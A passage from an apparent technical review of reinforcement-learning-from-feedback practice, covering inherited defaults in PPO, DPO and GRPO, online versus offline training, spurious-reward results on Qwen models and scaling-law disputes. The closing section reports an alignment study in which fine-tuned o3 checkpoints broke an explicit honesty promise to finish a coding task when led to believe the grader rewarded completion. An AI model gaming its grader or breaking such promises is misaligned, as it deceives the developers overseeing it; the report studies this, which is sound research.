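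Disagreement among labelers also affects the conclusions researchers draw from simulated data. Dubois and colleagues found that, on general instructions, people agreed with each other 66 percent of the time and GPT-4 agreed with people 65 percent of the time. Yet replacing people with GPT-4 alone gave misleading results about over-optimization, because its choices were too consistent. Training behaved as it did with human labels only after the team simulated 13 annotators and reversed a quarter of their choices at random. A method that shows no over-optimization with clean simulated labels may still over-optimize with human ones.

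### Comparisons instead of scores

Ziegler and colleagues first asked labelers to rate each answer from 1 to 10. A rating can carry more information than a choice, but two good labelers might give the same answer quite different numbers. Many ratings clustered around 7 and 8, which let careless workers pass quality checks by always giving one of those numbers. Ratings also drifted during training as labelers got used to better answers. The team switched to comparisons, which worked almost as well as exact scores in tests with artificial tasks.

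These are good reasons, based on experience. Dubois and colleagues later studied pairwise feedback because of its central role in recent models, which was closer to following a convention.

A comparison can still record how strong a preference is, but the early teams made little use of this. Stiennon and colleagues collected a 9-point rating of confidence, but their loss used only which summary won. Bai and colleagues discarded the weakest preferences and gave all the others equal weight, however strong they were.

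More recent work has tested alternatives to these either-or labels. In *Towards Bridging the Gap Between Offline and Iterative Alignment via Preference Distillation*, Zhang, Zhou and Cai (2026) trained a separate preference model on ordinary comparisons and used its predicted probabilities as labels. If that model predicts that 60 percent of people would choose an answer, the policy trains on 60 percent rather than on a certain win. This method outperformed others that train on a fixed dataset. Zeng and colleagues used no human comparisons.

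### From online labels to fixed datasets

In the 2019 summarization work, Ziegler and colleagues had people label new summaries while the policy was still training, to keep the reward model reliable as the policy changed. They requested labels quickly at first and more slowly later, so that halfway through training they had three quarters of the labels they would add.

The evidence that the online policy was better is weaker than the most quoted number makes it look. The 71 percent preference for that policy on Reddit posts comes from the paper's introduction, but the results table has 64 percent. In the same table, a policy trained with 60,000 labels beat one trained with 30,000 only 40 percent of the time, which makes little sense unless the results are very noisy.

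Online labeling also made quality control difficult. By the time the team identified a worker who labeled poorly, the reward model might already have trained on that worker's labels, and the team often noticed a drop in quality only after a run had ended. The researchers partly blamed this difficulty for their failure to notice that labelers were rewarding copying. They recommended collecting labels in large batches between training runs, and Stiennon and colleagues did so the following year.

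Stiennon and colleagues called their approach "offline", although their labelers kept judging summaries from new policies. About 23 percent of the comparisons used to train the final reward model included at least one summary from a policy already trained with reinforcement learning. In later papers, "offline" usually means that the data never changes and the policy writes nothing during training. "Online" is also ambiguous, because it can refer to new human labels or to new answers from the policy.

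| Arrangement | Human comparisons | Policy writes new answers during training | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous labeling | Arrive throughout training | Yes | Ziegler and colleagues, summarization |
| Batches | Arrive between training runs | Yes | Stiennon and colleagues; Bai and colleagues |
| Fixed comparisons with a reward model | Never change | Yes | Hugging Face, 2024 reproduction |
| Fully offline | Never change | No | DPO |

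Bai and colleagues provided better evidence for new labels in 2022. They updated their models about once a week and had crowdworkers compare the latest replies. To check that the benefit didn't come just from having more data, they trained two 52-billion-parameter policies with the same settings and about 44,000 comparisons each. One policy's comparisons used only replies from the first models, while the other's used an equal mix of those replies, replies a reward model had picked as the best of several, and replies from the RLHF models. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained on the mix. Dataset size can't explain this result, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the gain came from the RLHF replies.

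Most researchers couldn't repeat this because they had no labelers. They did have the released comparisons, and DPO let them train on those directly. When someone trains a Pythia model with DPO on the TL;DR data, every summary comes from a Reddit user or one of OpenAI's models, so the Pythia model gets no feedback on its own mistakes.

### Online against offline since 2024

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Google DeepMind, 2024) found that online methods, which generate new answers during training, clearly outperformed offline methods, which learn from a fixed dataset. Neither the range nor the quality of the answers in that dataset could explain the gap alone. Offline training made policies better at telling which of two answers people would prefer but worse at writing good ones, while online training had the opposite effect.

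A common explanation is that the policy trains on one kind of text and then has to produce another. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) argued that offline methods also do little to constrain the policy once it has moved far from the reference policy. Its solution keeps the fixed dataset but reweights the answers to estimate what online training would have done.

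Zhang and colleagues found another cause. They compared ordinary DPO with iterative DPO, in which the policy generates new answers, a separate preference model picks the best and worst, and DPO trains on those pairs. Both methods started with the same HH-RLHF data, relabeled by a "gold" reward model that also scored the results. The preference model was trained only on this data, so it gave iterative DPO no extra information about the gold model. Iterative DPO still did better with Pythia models of 1.4 and 2.8 billion parameters.

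The separate preference model was part of the reason. DPO has no such model and treats changes in the policy's own probabilities as a measure of preference. Zhang and colleagues found that this measure was less accurate on newly generated answers than a preference model trained on the same data. Hugging Face had found a similar difference on TL;DR in 2024, for three model sizes and four random seeds. Hugging Face suggested that training can easily change a reward model's score through its output layer, whereas DPO has to change the probabilities of many tokens.

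Zhang and colleagues then showed that a policy could get much of this benefit without generating new answers. Their method, which trains on predicted probabilities, did about as well as iterative DPO with about 42 percent less training time. They still thought new answers partly explained the gap, and their controlled tests used small models.

New answers also have limits. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that online methods can only rank answers the policy writes, so they can't teach a good behavior that it almost never produces. Offline methods remain simpler and need fewer resources. *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) acknowledges the online advantage but argues that offline methods are still worth improving. Some papers don't compare the two approaches. *Offline Preference Optimization via Maximum Marginal Likelihood Estimation* (2025), for example,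 tested its new method only on a fixed dataset and left comparisons with PPO and GRPO to future work.

By late 2026, the evidence favors generating new answers when a good reward model is available, although researchers still disagree about how much of the benefit comes from the new answers and how much from the reward model. OpenAI's original reasons for avoiding continuous labeling don't apply to this kind of online training. A reward model scores answers immediately and stays consistent without supervision. Even in 2023, Dubois and colleagues could simulate 1,000 human comparisons for $6.

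*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe, shows that a project may now need little of an old preference dataset. It uses 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF but does not train on any of the dataset's replies or human choices. Instead, the policy generates new answers, and an openly available reward model scores them.

There is much less evidence on whether new human labels are worth their cost. The 2019 comparison was noisy, and the 2022 experiment at Anthropic mixed two kinds of new data. Zhang and colleagues used a reward model in place of people, so their results can't show whether a person would notice a fault that the reward model missed in the latest answers.

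## The defaults of the newer methods, DPO and GRPO

Researchers who replace PPO with DPO or GRPO no longer need a critic, so they no longer inherit the defaults for its starting weights and lambda. But both formulas keep parts of the older method, and researchers now copy new numbers from the papers that introduced DPO and GRPO.

### What DPO keeps from the older method

DPO starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which multiplies each answer's probability under the reference policy by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, solved this formula for the reward:

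$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when the pairwise loss subtracts one reward from another. With the policy in training in place of $\pi^*$, what remains of each answer's reward is $\beta\,h(y)$, where

$$h(y) = \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

The loss is then

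$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(h(y_w) - h(y_l))\big)\big]$$

Only the policy and the reference policy appear in it, which is why DPO needs no separate reward model.

DPO keeps three parts of the older method. The data still consists of pairs of replies, one preferred and one rejected. The reference policy is still frozen, and it is still the SFT model where one exists. Anthropic's dialogue data came without an SFT model, so Rafailov and colleagues made one by fine-tuning on the preferred replies.

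The third part is the KL-penalized objective, which is harder to remove from DPO than from PPO or GRPO. A researcher using PPO or GRPO can set beta to 0 and train on the reward alone, but in DPO a beta of 0 makes the loss equal to $\log 2$ for every policy, so the policy learns nothing. Lambert explains that DPO solves for the best policy at the one penalty strength that beta specifies.

### DPO's settings

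Rafailov and colleagues used a beta of 0.1, a learning rate of $10^{-6}$ and a batch size of 64 unless they noted otherwise. For Reddit summaries they used a beta of 0.5, without giving a reason. The lower beta requires a much larger change in the policy. For DPO to predict a 73 percent preference for the better answer, the policy must raise the odds of that answer over the worse one by a factor of $e^{1/\beta}$ relative to the reference policy. That factor is about 7 when beta is 0.5 and about 22,000 when it is 0.1.

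The team tried betas from 0.05 to 5 on a simple task, continuing film reviews in a positive tone. But it wrote that it had not meaningfully tuned beta for the summarization experiment, and it presented good results with so little tuning as an advantage of DPO. According to GPT-4, DPO's summaries beat the Reddit users' own about 61 percent of the time, compared with 57 percent for PPO's.

In a direct comparison, people preferred DPO's summaries to PPO's 58 percent of the time. GPT-4 chose DPO's summaries 54 percent of the time when its instructions also asked for conciseness, but only 47 percent when they did not. The team used the instructions that asked for conciseness for its main results because GPT-4's choices then agreed better with people's.

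The default values spread quickly. TRL's DPO program defaults to a beta of 0.1 and a learning rate of $10^{-6}$. Hugging Face and the Allen Institute for AI also used a beta of 0.1 for Zephyr and Tülu 2, two popular open chat models of 2023, but both lowered the learning rate to $5 \times 10^{-7}$ and the batch size to 32.

Two 2024 studies re-examined the parts DPO had inherited. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* found that results were sensitive to beta, and that a stronger reference policy helped only if it was similar to the model being trained. *Learn Your Reference Policy for Real Good Alignment* updated the reference policy during training and got better results than ordinary DPO on Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data.

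### GRPO's two divisions

GRPO's formula contains two divisions that affect how strongly each answer counts. If an answer has reward $r_i$ and length $|y_i|$, each of its tokens gets the weight

$$\frac{1}{|y_i|} \cdot \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

where $\bar{r}$ and $\sigma_r$ are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, showed that both divisions bias the training.

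Suppose the policy generates four answers to a mathematics problem, two correct and two wrong. The mean and standard deviation of the rewards are both 0.5, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong answer has an advantage of −1.

| Answer | Length in tokens | Advantage | Weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 200 | 1 | 0.005 |
| Correct | 1,000 | 1 | 0.001 |
| Wrong | 200 | −1 | −0.005 |
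| Wrong | 1,000 | −1 | −0.001 |

Training discourages each token of the short wrong answer five times as strongly as each token of the long one. The token that ended the short answer therefore gets five times the penalty of any repetition that stretched out the long one. As a result, when the policy can't solve a problem, it learns to write longer wrong answers. Among correct answers, training favors shorter ones, but hard problems yield few correct answers.

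The other division, by the standard deviation, changes how much each problem counts. If 8 of 16 answers are correct, the standard deviation is 0.5, so the division doubles the advantages. If only one answer is correct, or only one is wrong, the standard deviation is about 0.24, so the division multiplies them by about 4. The one exceptional answer in such a group has an advantage of magnitude 3.9, but the average magnitude over all 16 answers is only 0.48, compared with 1 for the evenly split problem. The division therefore reduces the lead of evenly split problems but does not reverse it. *What Broke & Why*, a practical guide from November 2026, says that very easy and very hard problems get larger advantages than evenly split ones, but this is true only of the exceptional answer.

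DeepSeek's R1-Zero, a version of R1 trained without supervised examples, wrote longer and longer answers as training went on, and many people took this as a sign that it was learning to reflect. Liu, Chen and colleagues argued that the length bias in GRPO's formula was partly responsible. They removed both divisions, called the result Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right") and compared it with the original on a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters. Answers grew longer under both methods while the reward was rising, but only GRPO's kept growing after the reward had slowed. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were also much shorter, and its accuracy was about the same.

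*RL in Name Only?* (2025) reached the same explanation and traced much of the lengthening to training on incorrect answers. But not every result obtained with the original formula depends on the bias. *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025) used the corrected formula to repeat its comparison of training on correct and incorrect answers, and found the same trends.

GRPO may have inherited its division by length from older code. Liu, Chen and colleagues checked five open PPO programs, including those in TRL and verl, and found that all five divided the loss by the length of the answer, although PPO's formula does not. The practice was older than GRPO, and they suspected that it came from pretraining code, where every block of text has the same length and dividing by it does no harm. If so, programmers carried it over to a setting where lengths vary, and GRPO made it part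 of the published method.

### How TRL responded

By mid-2026, TRL had adopted part of this correction. According to *GRPO Trainer*, Hugging Face's manual page for TRL's GRPO program, the default loss now divides by the total number of tokens in all the answers, as DAPO does, rather than by the length of each answer. Every token in a batch therefore has the same weight apart from its advantage. This reduces the length bias but does not remove it, according to the manual, because the weight still shrinks when the whole batch gets longer. Users can remove the bias by choosing the Dr. GRPO loss, which divides by a constant.

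TRL still divides by the group's standard deviation unless the user turns this off. Hugging Face's *Paper Index* lists settings for reproducing many papers, but its entry for Dr. GRPO selects the corrected loss without turning off this division. A user who copies those settings gets only one of the paper's two changes.

Practice can move far from a method's best-known use. The same index lists DeepSeek-R1's clip range as 10, compared with PPO's familiar value of 0.2. A range of 10 lets a token's probability grow elevenfold before clipping takes effect.

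### Two broad studies of training tricks

By the middle of 2025, researchers had proposed so many changes to GRPO that papers contradicted each other. Two large studies tested the changes side by side.

The first study, *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), came from Alibaba and several universities. The team trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters in one software framework. For each size, it used both a base model, which has had only pretraining, and an aligned model, which has also been trained to follow instructions. The training problems came in three levels of difficulty, with 5,000 at each level, and the team tested the models on six mathematics benchmarks.

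The results depended heavily on the model and the data. On easy problems, the rewards soon became nearly identical, so dividing by their standard deviation made the updates too large and training unstable. The division made little difference on hard problems. Averaging the loss over all tokens helped base models, but aligned models usually did better with GRPO's original averaging, which causes the length bias.

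The Alibaba team also tested a newer default, DAPO's upper clip limit of 0.28, which most papers were copying by August 2025. Raising the limit from 0.2 helped the aligned models, but it did little for the base models and sometimes made them worse. The larger aligned model did best at 0.28, and the smaller one did best at 0.32, the highest value tested.

Finally, the team combined just two changes, averaging over tokens and dividing by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group. On base models, the combination beat both GRPO and DAPO, which has several more components. The evidence is mostly training curves from one model family, and the team warned that other families might behave differently.

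The second study was much larger. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, used more than 400,000 GPU-hours, mostly to train a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics. They described each training method by a curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $C$ is the computation used so far, $R$ is the share of held-out problems the model solves, and $R_0$ is its starting score. $A$ is the ceiling that the score approaches, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the computation needed to reach half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises.

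The curve shows how a short experiment can favor the wrong method. Suppose two methods start at 20 percent and $B$ is 1. One has a ceiling of 50 percent and gets halfway there from its starting point in 1,000 GPU-hours, while the other has a ceiling of 60 percent and takes 2,500 to get halfway. After 1,000 hours the first leads by 35 to 31 percent, but after 16,000 the second leads by 55 to 48. Khatri and colleagues saw this pattern with batch size, as small batches looked better early but larger ones overtook them.

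They first tested changes one at a time on a version of GRPO, then combined the best into a recipe called ScaleRL. To check the combination, they reversed one choice at a time, training each run for 16,000 GPU-hours. Three identical runs gave performance ceilings within about 0.02 of each other.

The largest effect came from calculating the model's last layer in 32-bit precision, which raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. The software that generates answers and the software that trains the policy compute slightly different probabilities for the same token, and these errors enter the ratio that PPO and GRPO clip. The higher precision reduced the mismatch. In the finished recipe, the same change made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model but helped a larger one. The team therefore argued against leaving a setting at its default merely because one experiment finds no effect from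 changing it.

| Choice | Alibaba team | Khatri and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Dividing by the standard deviation | Harmful on easy problems, little effect on hard ones | Group, batch and no division all similar |
| Averaging the loss | Over tokens for base models, by answer for aligned ones | By prompt |
| DAPO's clipping | Helps aligned models, not base models | Lower ceiling than newer losses at first, similar ceiling within ScaleRL |

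The two teams did agree on subtracting the group's average reward and dividing by the standard deviation of the batch. This formula differs from both GRPO's original and Dr. GRPO's. The teams' agreement is better evidence than a shared setting in the early RLHF papers, because they tested the alternatives separately. TRL offers the formula as an option but not as the default.

Both teams also trained without a KL penalty throughout, as Liu, Chen and colleagues had done, so three of the main re-examinations of GRPO left another recent default untested.

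A successor paper, *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (October 2026), tested how far the curve can be trusted. In mathematics, its predictions were reliable up to about twice the computation used to fit it, but they varied more in coding and planning. The paper also noted that the ceiling usually becomes visible only late in training, after more computation than most groups can afford. Many researchers therefore can't measure the ceiling, even though it best distinguishes one recipe from another.

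### Qwen models and mathematics problems

Work on GRPO also acquired a standard setup, much as RLHF had with Reddit summaries. Researchers usually train one of Alibaba's Qwen models on mathematics problems. This is convenient because the models are open and come in small sizes, and researchers can check the answers with a rule. The opening example in TRL's GRPO manual also trains a small Qwen2.5 model on a mathematics dataset, so new users see this combination first.

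But Qwen2.5 models are unusual starting points. Liu, Chen and colleagues tested them with different templates (the fixed text that surrounds a question). The table shows the models' average scores on five mathematics benchmarks before any reinforcement learning.

| Model | DeepSeek-R1's template | Qwen's template | No template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 7.9% | 24.2% | 33.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.0% | 26.5% | 38.2% |

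Most base models need a template to answer questions, but these did best without one. The team suspected that Alibaba had pretrained them on questions joined to their answers. Given suitable training problems, reinforcement learning brought the smaller model to about 40 percent with any of the three templates. The reported gain would thus be about 32 points starting from R1's template but about 7 starting from no template, for almost the same final model. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model gained very little from the same kind of training until the team gave it more pretraining on mathematics.

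### Random rewards

In June 2025, *Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reported a more surprising result that raised doubts about the whole test. Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, after GRPO training on rewards that carried little or no information about correctness. The table shows the reported gains.

| What training rewarded | Gain in percentage points |
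|---|---|
| Correct answers | 29.1 |
| The most common of the model's own answers | 27.1 |
| Correct answers to a single training problem | 26.0 |
| Answers that matched a wrong label | 24.1 |
| Random answers | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the right format | 13.8 |

On Qwen, random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain from correct ones. Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 improved little or got worse with random rewards. A new training method tested only on Qwen could therefore appear to succeed even if its reward was useless. Shao and colleagues recommended testing on several kinds of model instead of "a single de facto choice".

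*Spurious Rewards* attributes the gain to clipping, a setting inherited from PPO. If a coin toss decides the reward, the increases and decreases in each token's probability should cancel on average, but clipping favors what the model already tends to do. The upper limit never stops a token with a probability of 90 percent from rising, because growing by a fifth would take it above 100 percent, while the lower limit does stop it from falling. In Qwen2.5-Math, this strengthened the habit of reasoning in computer code.

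Other researchers blamed the benchmark. When *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems, only correct rewards gave steady gains. The survey *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete 54.6 percent of the MATH-500 problems word for word after reading the first 60 percent of the text, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama 3.1. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposed that random rewards make Qwen2.5 retrieve memorized answers instead of reasoning. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025), however, argued that its own training data did not overlap with Qwen's.

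Memorization by Qwen can't be the full explanation, because some other models also respond to bad rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that such rewards helped a Llama model on two types of task, even though the model almost never reasoned in code. In October 2026, *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained an OLMo 2 model with random rewards on meaningless strings of tokens. The outcome depended heavily on whether an instruction to solve a mathematics problem came before the string, and Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 followed the same pattern. The instruction apparently brings out useful behavior that random updates can reinforce.

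Part of the measured gain may also come from baseline scores that are too low. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baseline scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results for the same models and found discrepancies.

The cause is still in dispute, but under every explanation, a benchmark older than the model can make almost any reward look useful. The result depends on the subject as well as the model. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) replaced some of the correct labels with the model's own most frequent wrong answers. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science with up to 70 percent of the labels wrong. On graph problems, however, they got worse at 50 percent, as Llama did in mathematics and science.

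### How long the defaults went untested

Researchers re-examined the newer defaults sooner after their introduction than most of the older ones. For each choice, the table lists the first later test described in this report that deliberately varied it.

| Default | Introduced | First re-examined | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate critic | 2020 | 2023 | About 3 years |
| Critic that starts from the reward model | 2020 | 2023 | About 3 years |
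| Lambda of 0.95 | 2020 | 2024 | About 4 years |
| DPO's beta of 0.1 | May 2023 | 2024 | About 1 year |
| GRPO's two divisions | February 2024 | March 2025 | 13 months |
| DAPO's upper clip limit of 0.28 | March 2025 | August 2025 | 5 months |

The KL penalty is an exception among the older choices, because Ziegler and colleagues trained without it in 2019 and Stiennon and colleagues varied its strength a year later. Few people used GRPO before DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and Liu, Chen and colleagues published their analysis two months later, so the gap for GRPO also overstates the delay.

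Many more researchers were working on language models by then, and tests had become cheaper. Testing the 2020 recipe required paid labelers or a good substitute for them, but a rule that checks mathematics answers costs almost nothing. This low cost also helps explain why so many of the newer tests used the same models and the same kind of problem.

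## The argument that inherited defaults limit what gets tested

Copying a setting from an early paper may narrow what researchers try, as well as lower a score. Fishman and Hancox-Li make a general version of this argument, listing path dependence and a loss of methodological diversity among the risks when one method spreads through machine learning. The argument has four premises when applied to RLHF.

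1. Researchers copy many settings without testing them.
2. Departing from a copied setting costs computing time, comparability with earlier results and some of the reviewers' trust.
3. Results depend on the settings, so a good method can look bad because of a setting that suits a different one.
4. Few researchers gain anything from retesting a default.

If all four hold, some workable alternatives go untested and some published findings hold only under the defaults. Researchers can show that a finding depends on a default by changing the default and checking whether the finding still holds. It is harder to prove that workable alternatives go untested, because there are no results to show that an untested alternative works.

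### Copying, and what it costs to stop

The first premise is true of some projects. Zeng and colleagues reused 13 of 14 settings from one table, and EasyDeL copied TRL's PPO values without explaining them. But Dubois and colleagues tested an inherited choice before adopting it, and nobody has counted how common each practice is. Copying a setting also tests it weakly, because a user whose model trains well learns that the setting isn't disastrous, though not whether another value would do better.

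To estimate the computing cost in the second premise, suppose a team wants to try three values each of beta, lambda, the clip range, the number of epochs and the learning rate. That makes 243 combinations, or 972 runs with four random seeds each. One summarization run of OpenAI's 2019 code cost Hugging Face nearly $3,000. At that price, the 972 runs would cost about $2.9 million. Changing one setting at a time would take only 44 runs and cost about $130,000, but it would miss interactions between settings, which were large in *VAPO*. Runs with small models on modern hardware cost far less, though their results may not carry over to large models.

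Costs at the largest scale are rising. Lambert (2026) warned in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* that complete post-training, meaning all the training that follows pretraining, is becoming too expensive for groups without large budgets. He cited an estimate that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5 to 55 percent of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing between early 2024 and late 2026. In one of Microsoft's production runs, the median attempt at a software engineering task took 93 minutes and 249 turns, so few outsiders could repeat such a run to check a single setting.

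A team that changes beta also loses comparability and has to rerun its baselines. The claim about reviewers has the least support. It rests mostly on interviews, and few of the researchers Gururaja and colleagues spoke to blamed hostility to new ideas.

A default can last simply because nobody expects the alternative to be better, even when trying it would take little effort. Fishman and Hancox-Li describe a change to artificial neurons, based on how biological ones combine their inputs, that would often take a single line of code. Few researchers have adopted it, because imitating the brain is not their main aim.

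### When the settings produced the result

The third premise has the best evidence, some of it from other parts of machine learning. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI estimated how to divide a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. With $C$ for the computation, they found that the best model size grows as

$$N \propto C^{0.73}$$

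In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind put the exponent at about 0.5. This implies that a developer with 100 times the computation should make both the model and its training text about ten times larger. The earlier estimate implied a model about 29 times larger, trained on 3.5 times as much text.

GPT-3 and DeepMind's Gopher were both trained on about 300 billion tokens, although GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and Gopher had 280 billion. Hoffmann and colleagues used roughly the same amount of computing as Gopher to train Chinchilla, a model a quarter of Gopher's size, on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, more than 7 points above Gopher.

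Hoffmann and colleagues blamed the learning-rate schedule. Kaplan's team had used one schedule for nearly all its runs, raising the learning rate over the first 3,000 steps and then lowering it over the rest of the 250,000 steps. The loss partway through such a run is higher than that of a shorter run whose learning rate has already come down, so short training looked less useful than it was.

Later experiments showed that this plausible explanation was mostly wrong. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Tomer Porian and colleagues reproduced the 2020 result and then changed one factor at a time. They traced the gap to three causes: Kaplan's team had left out the last layer's computation, used too long a warm-up for small models, and failed to adjust the optimizer to the model's size. Once Porian's team corrected these, their results agreed with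 Hoffmann's even without careful learning-rate decay.

Hoffmann's team had correctly suspected the schedule, but the problem was its warm-up rather than the part they had blamed. Each of Kaplan's steps used about 524,000 tokens, so the warm-up took about 1.6 billion. A model with 10 million parameters needs only about 200 million tokens by the common rule of 20 per parameter, so it would have finished training about an eighth of the way through its warm-up. This distorted the results more at small budgets than at large ones, which changed the slope of the fitted line. Tim Pearce and Jinyeop Song, in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024), attributed much of the gap to a related choice, counting parameters without the embedding layers while studying small models, where those layers matter most.

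A second case concerns metric learning, which trains a network to place similar images close together. Many papers had reported large gains over two old methods, the contrastive and triplet losses. Kevin Musgrave, Serge Belongie and Ser-Nam Lim checked these claims in *A Metric Learning Reality Check* (2020). They found that some papers had paired a new method with a stronger network than the old methods had used, and that many had used the test data to choose their settings. They then retested every method on the same network, with 50 rounds of automated search to choose each method's settings. On a standard set of bird photographs, accuracy ranged from about 63 to 68 percent, and the contrastive loss, from 2006, scored highest.

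Both cases support the premise that results depend on settings, but the metric-learning case weakens the argument built on it. Careless comparisons made the new metric-learning methods look too good because their inventors had tuned them but not the old ones. A researcher proposing an alternative to PPO has the same incentive to neglect the PPO baseline. Inherited settings can therefore hurt the method they came with, as they hurt PPO on long reasoning tasks until ByteDance corrected PPO's critic.

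Settings can also determine whether an effect appears at all, as with the gains from random rewards on Qwen models. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) compares Qwen2.5-Math-7B with OLMo 3, which did not improve, and proposes an explanation that involves two conventions, using Qwen as the base model and training only on mathematics. If a model is already likely to write the correct answer, and every prompt is of a kind it handles well, even a random reward can reinforce good answers.

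### Who retests defaults

The fourth premise is too strong. Researchers now re-examine new defaults within months, and several well-known papers have come from this. But many of these papers also introduced a replacement. The retests of PPO's critic, GRPO's formula and the KL penalty came with VC-PPO, Dr. GRPO and gradient regularization, respectively. Wei and colleagues' comparison of PPO and GRPO is closer to a pure retest.

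A researcher who retests a default and finds nothing wrong has no new method to present. Such results are therefore probably published less often, although no one has measured this effect in RLHF research. If so, the published record overstates how often inherited defaults fail. The premise is more convincing as a claim about retests that confirm a default than about retests in general.

### The case for the defaults

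Defenders of the early recipes can point out that the researchers who developed them did more tuning than most of those who copied them. Together, the three OpenAI teams varied the KL penalty, the kind of critic and the size of the reward model. It is sensible for a small laboratory to copy these settings, because it can then rely on experiments it could not have afforded.

That defense covers only the settings the teams tested, and the value that did best in tests did not always become the default. TRL's default beta for PPO comes from the summarization project and is higher than the values that did best for InstructGPT. It may have suited Reddit summaries, but someone who trains a general assistant with TRL gets the same value by default.

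Comparability is a better reason to keep a default. If every team chose its own model, data, judge and beta, no one could tell why two results differed. But researchers don't have to share every setting. Musgrave and colleagues used the same network for all methods but tuned each method's own settings separately. In RLHF, teams could share the SFT model, the prompts and the judge while tuning beta and lambda for each method. They would still need to check that the results hold under other conditions. According to Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, critics of machine-learning benchmarks have questioned a similar habit of favoring internal validity, which concerns consistency under similar conditions, over external validity, which concerns the world outside the test.

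The past two years are harder to explain with this argument, because methods changed faster than they should have if the field were locked in to its early choices. Researchers working on reasoning dropped the KL penalty and the critic soon after the task changed, and others fixed how the critic was initialized. Lambert judged in November 2026 that the shape of post-training recipes had changed more in the past year than in the three years before it. The developers of several leading open models have replaced InstructGPT's three steps with a process that trains many specialist models and then combines what they have learned in a single model.

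This is a strong objection to any claim of lock-in, but the defaults that were replaced had mostly failed in visible ways. PPO's answers collapsed, or a rule-based check showed that accuracy had dropped. A default that made a model slightly more willing to deceive would not lower its mathematics score, so nobody would have the same reason to replace it. New defaults can also spread quickly without careful testing, as GRPO's weaker form of the KL penalty did when people adopted it with the algorithm before anyone had thoroughly compared the alternatives.

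The last objection is that public defaults may have little to do with the models people use. Leading laboratories have the money and the commercial incentive to tune their recipes, and they may have abandoned a lambda of 0.95 or a frozen reference policy years ago without disclosing it. If so, the argument applies to software libraries and academic papers but not to the companies building the strongest systems.

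Outsiders can't check how far this is true. Companies have inherited defaults of their own, such as the starting point of InstructGPT's reward model. They also tune for the qualities they measure, which may not include every side effect of training. If private recipes really are different, public research on the defaults may have little bearing on deployed models, which would make the problem worse for alignment researchers outside the companies.

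OpenAI reported that reinforcement learning that rewards traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios also improves a model on many other alignment tests. To replicate this, Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, had to build their own scenarios, because the details of OpenAI's training environments and data are not public. They reproduced the main results on GPT-OSS-20B, one of OpenAI's open-weight models, using 100 steps of GRPO, but the effect was much weaker on two other models. They suspected that their synthetic data was not good enough for newer models, which also had less room to improve. Without OpenAI's environments and data, it is hard to tell whether the method depends on the model or the reconstruction missed something.

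### Varying the training in alignment research

Alignment researchers often study how a finished model behaves. This can reveal a problem, but not which part of training caused it. In 2026, several groups varied the training instead.

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI, examines whether a model does what its developers want or what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is the automated process that scores answers during training. Both kinds of model behave identically when the grader rewards what the developers want, so the researchers set the developers' wishes and the grader's rewards in conflict.

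The team fine-tuned two versions of a checkpoint, a saved copy of a model from partway through training, on invented documents such as news articles and memos. In one version's documents, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership values honesty. In the other's, the preferences are reversed. Each version was trained on about 20 million tokens. The team then gave both a coding task that could be completed only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest. If the two versions behave differently, the difference comes from what they learned about the grader and the leadership.

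The checkpoints came from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader said to reward completion | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

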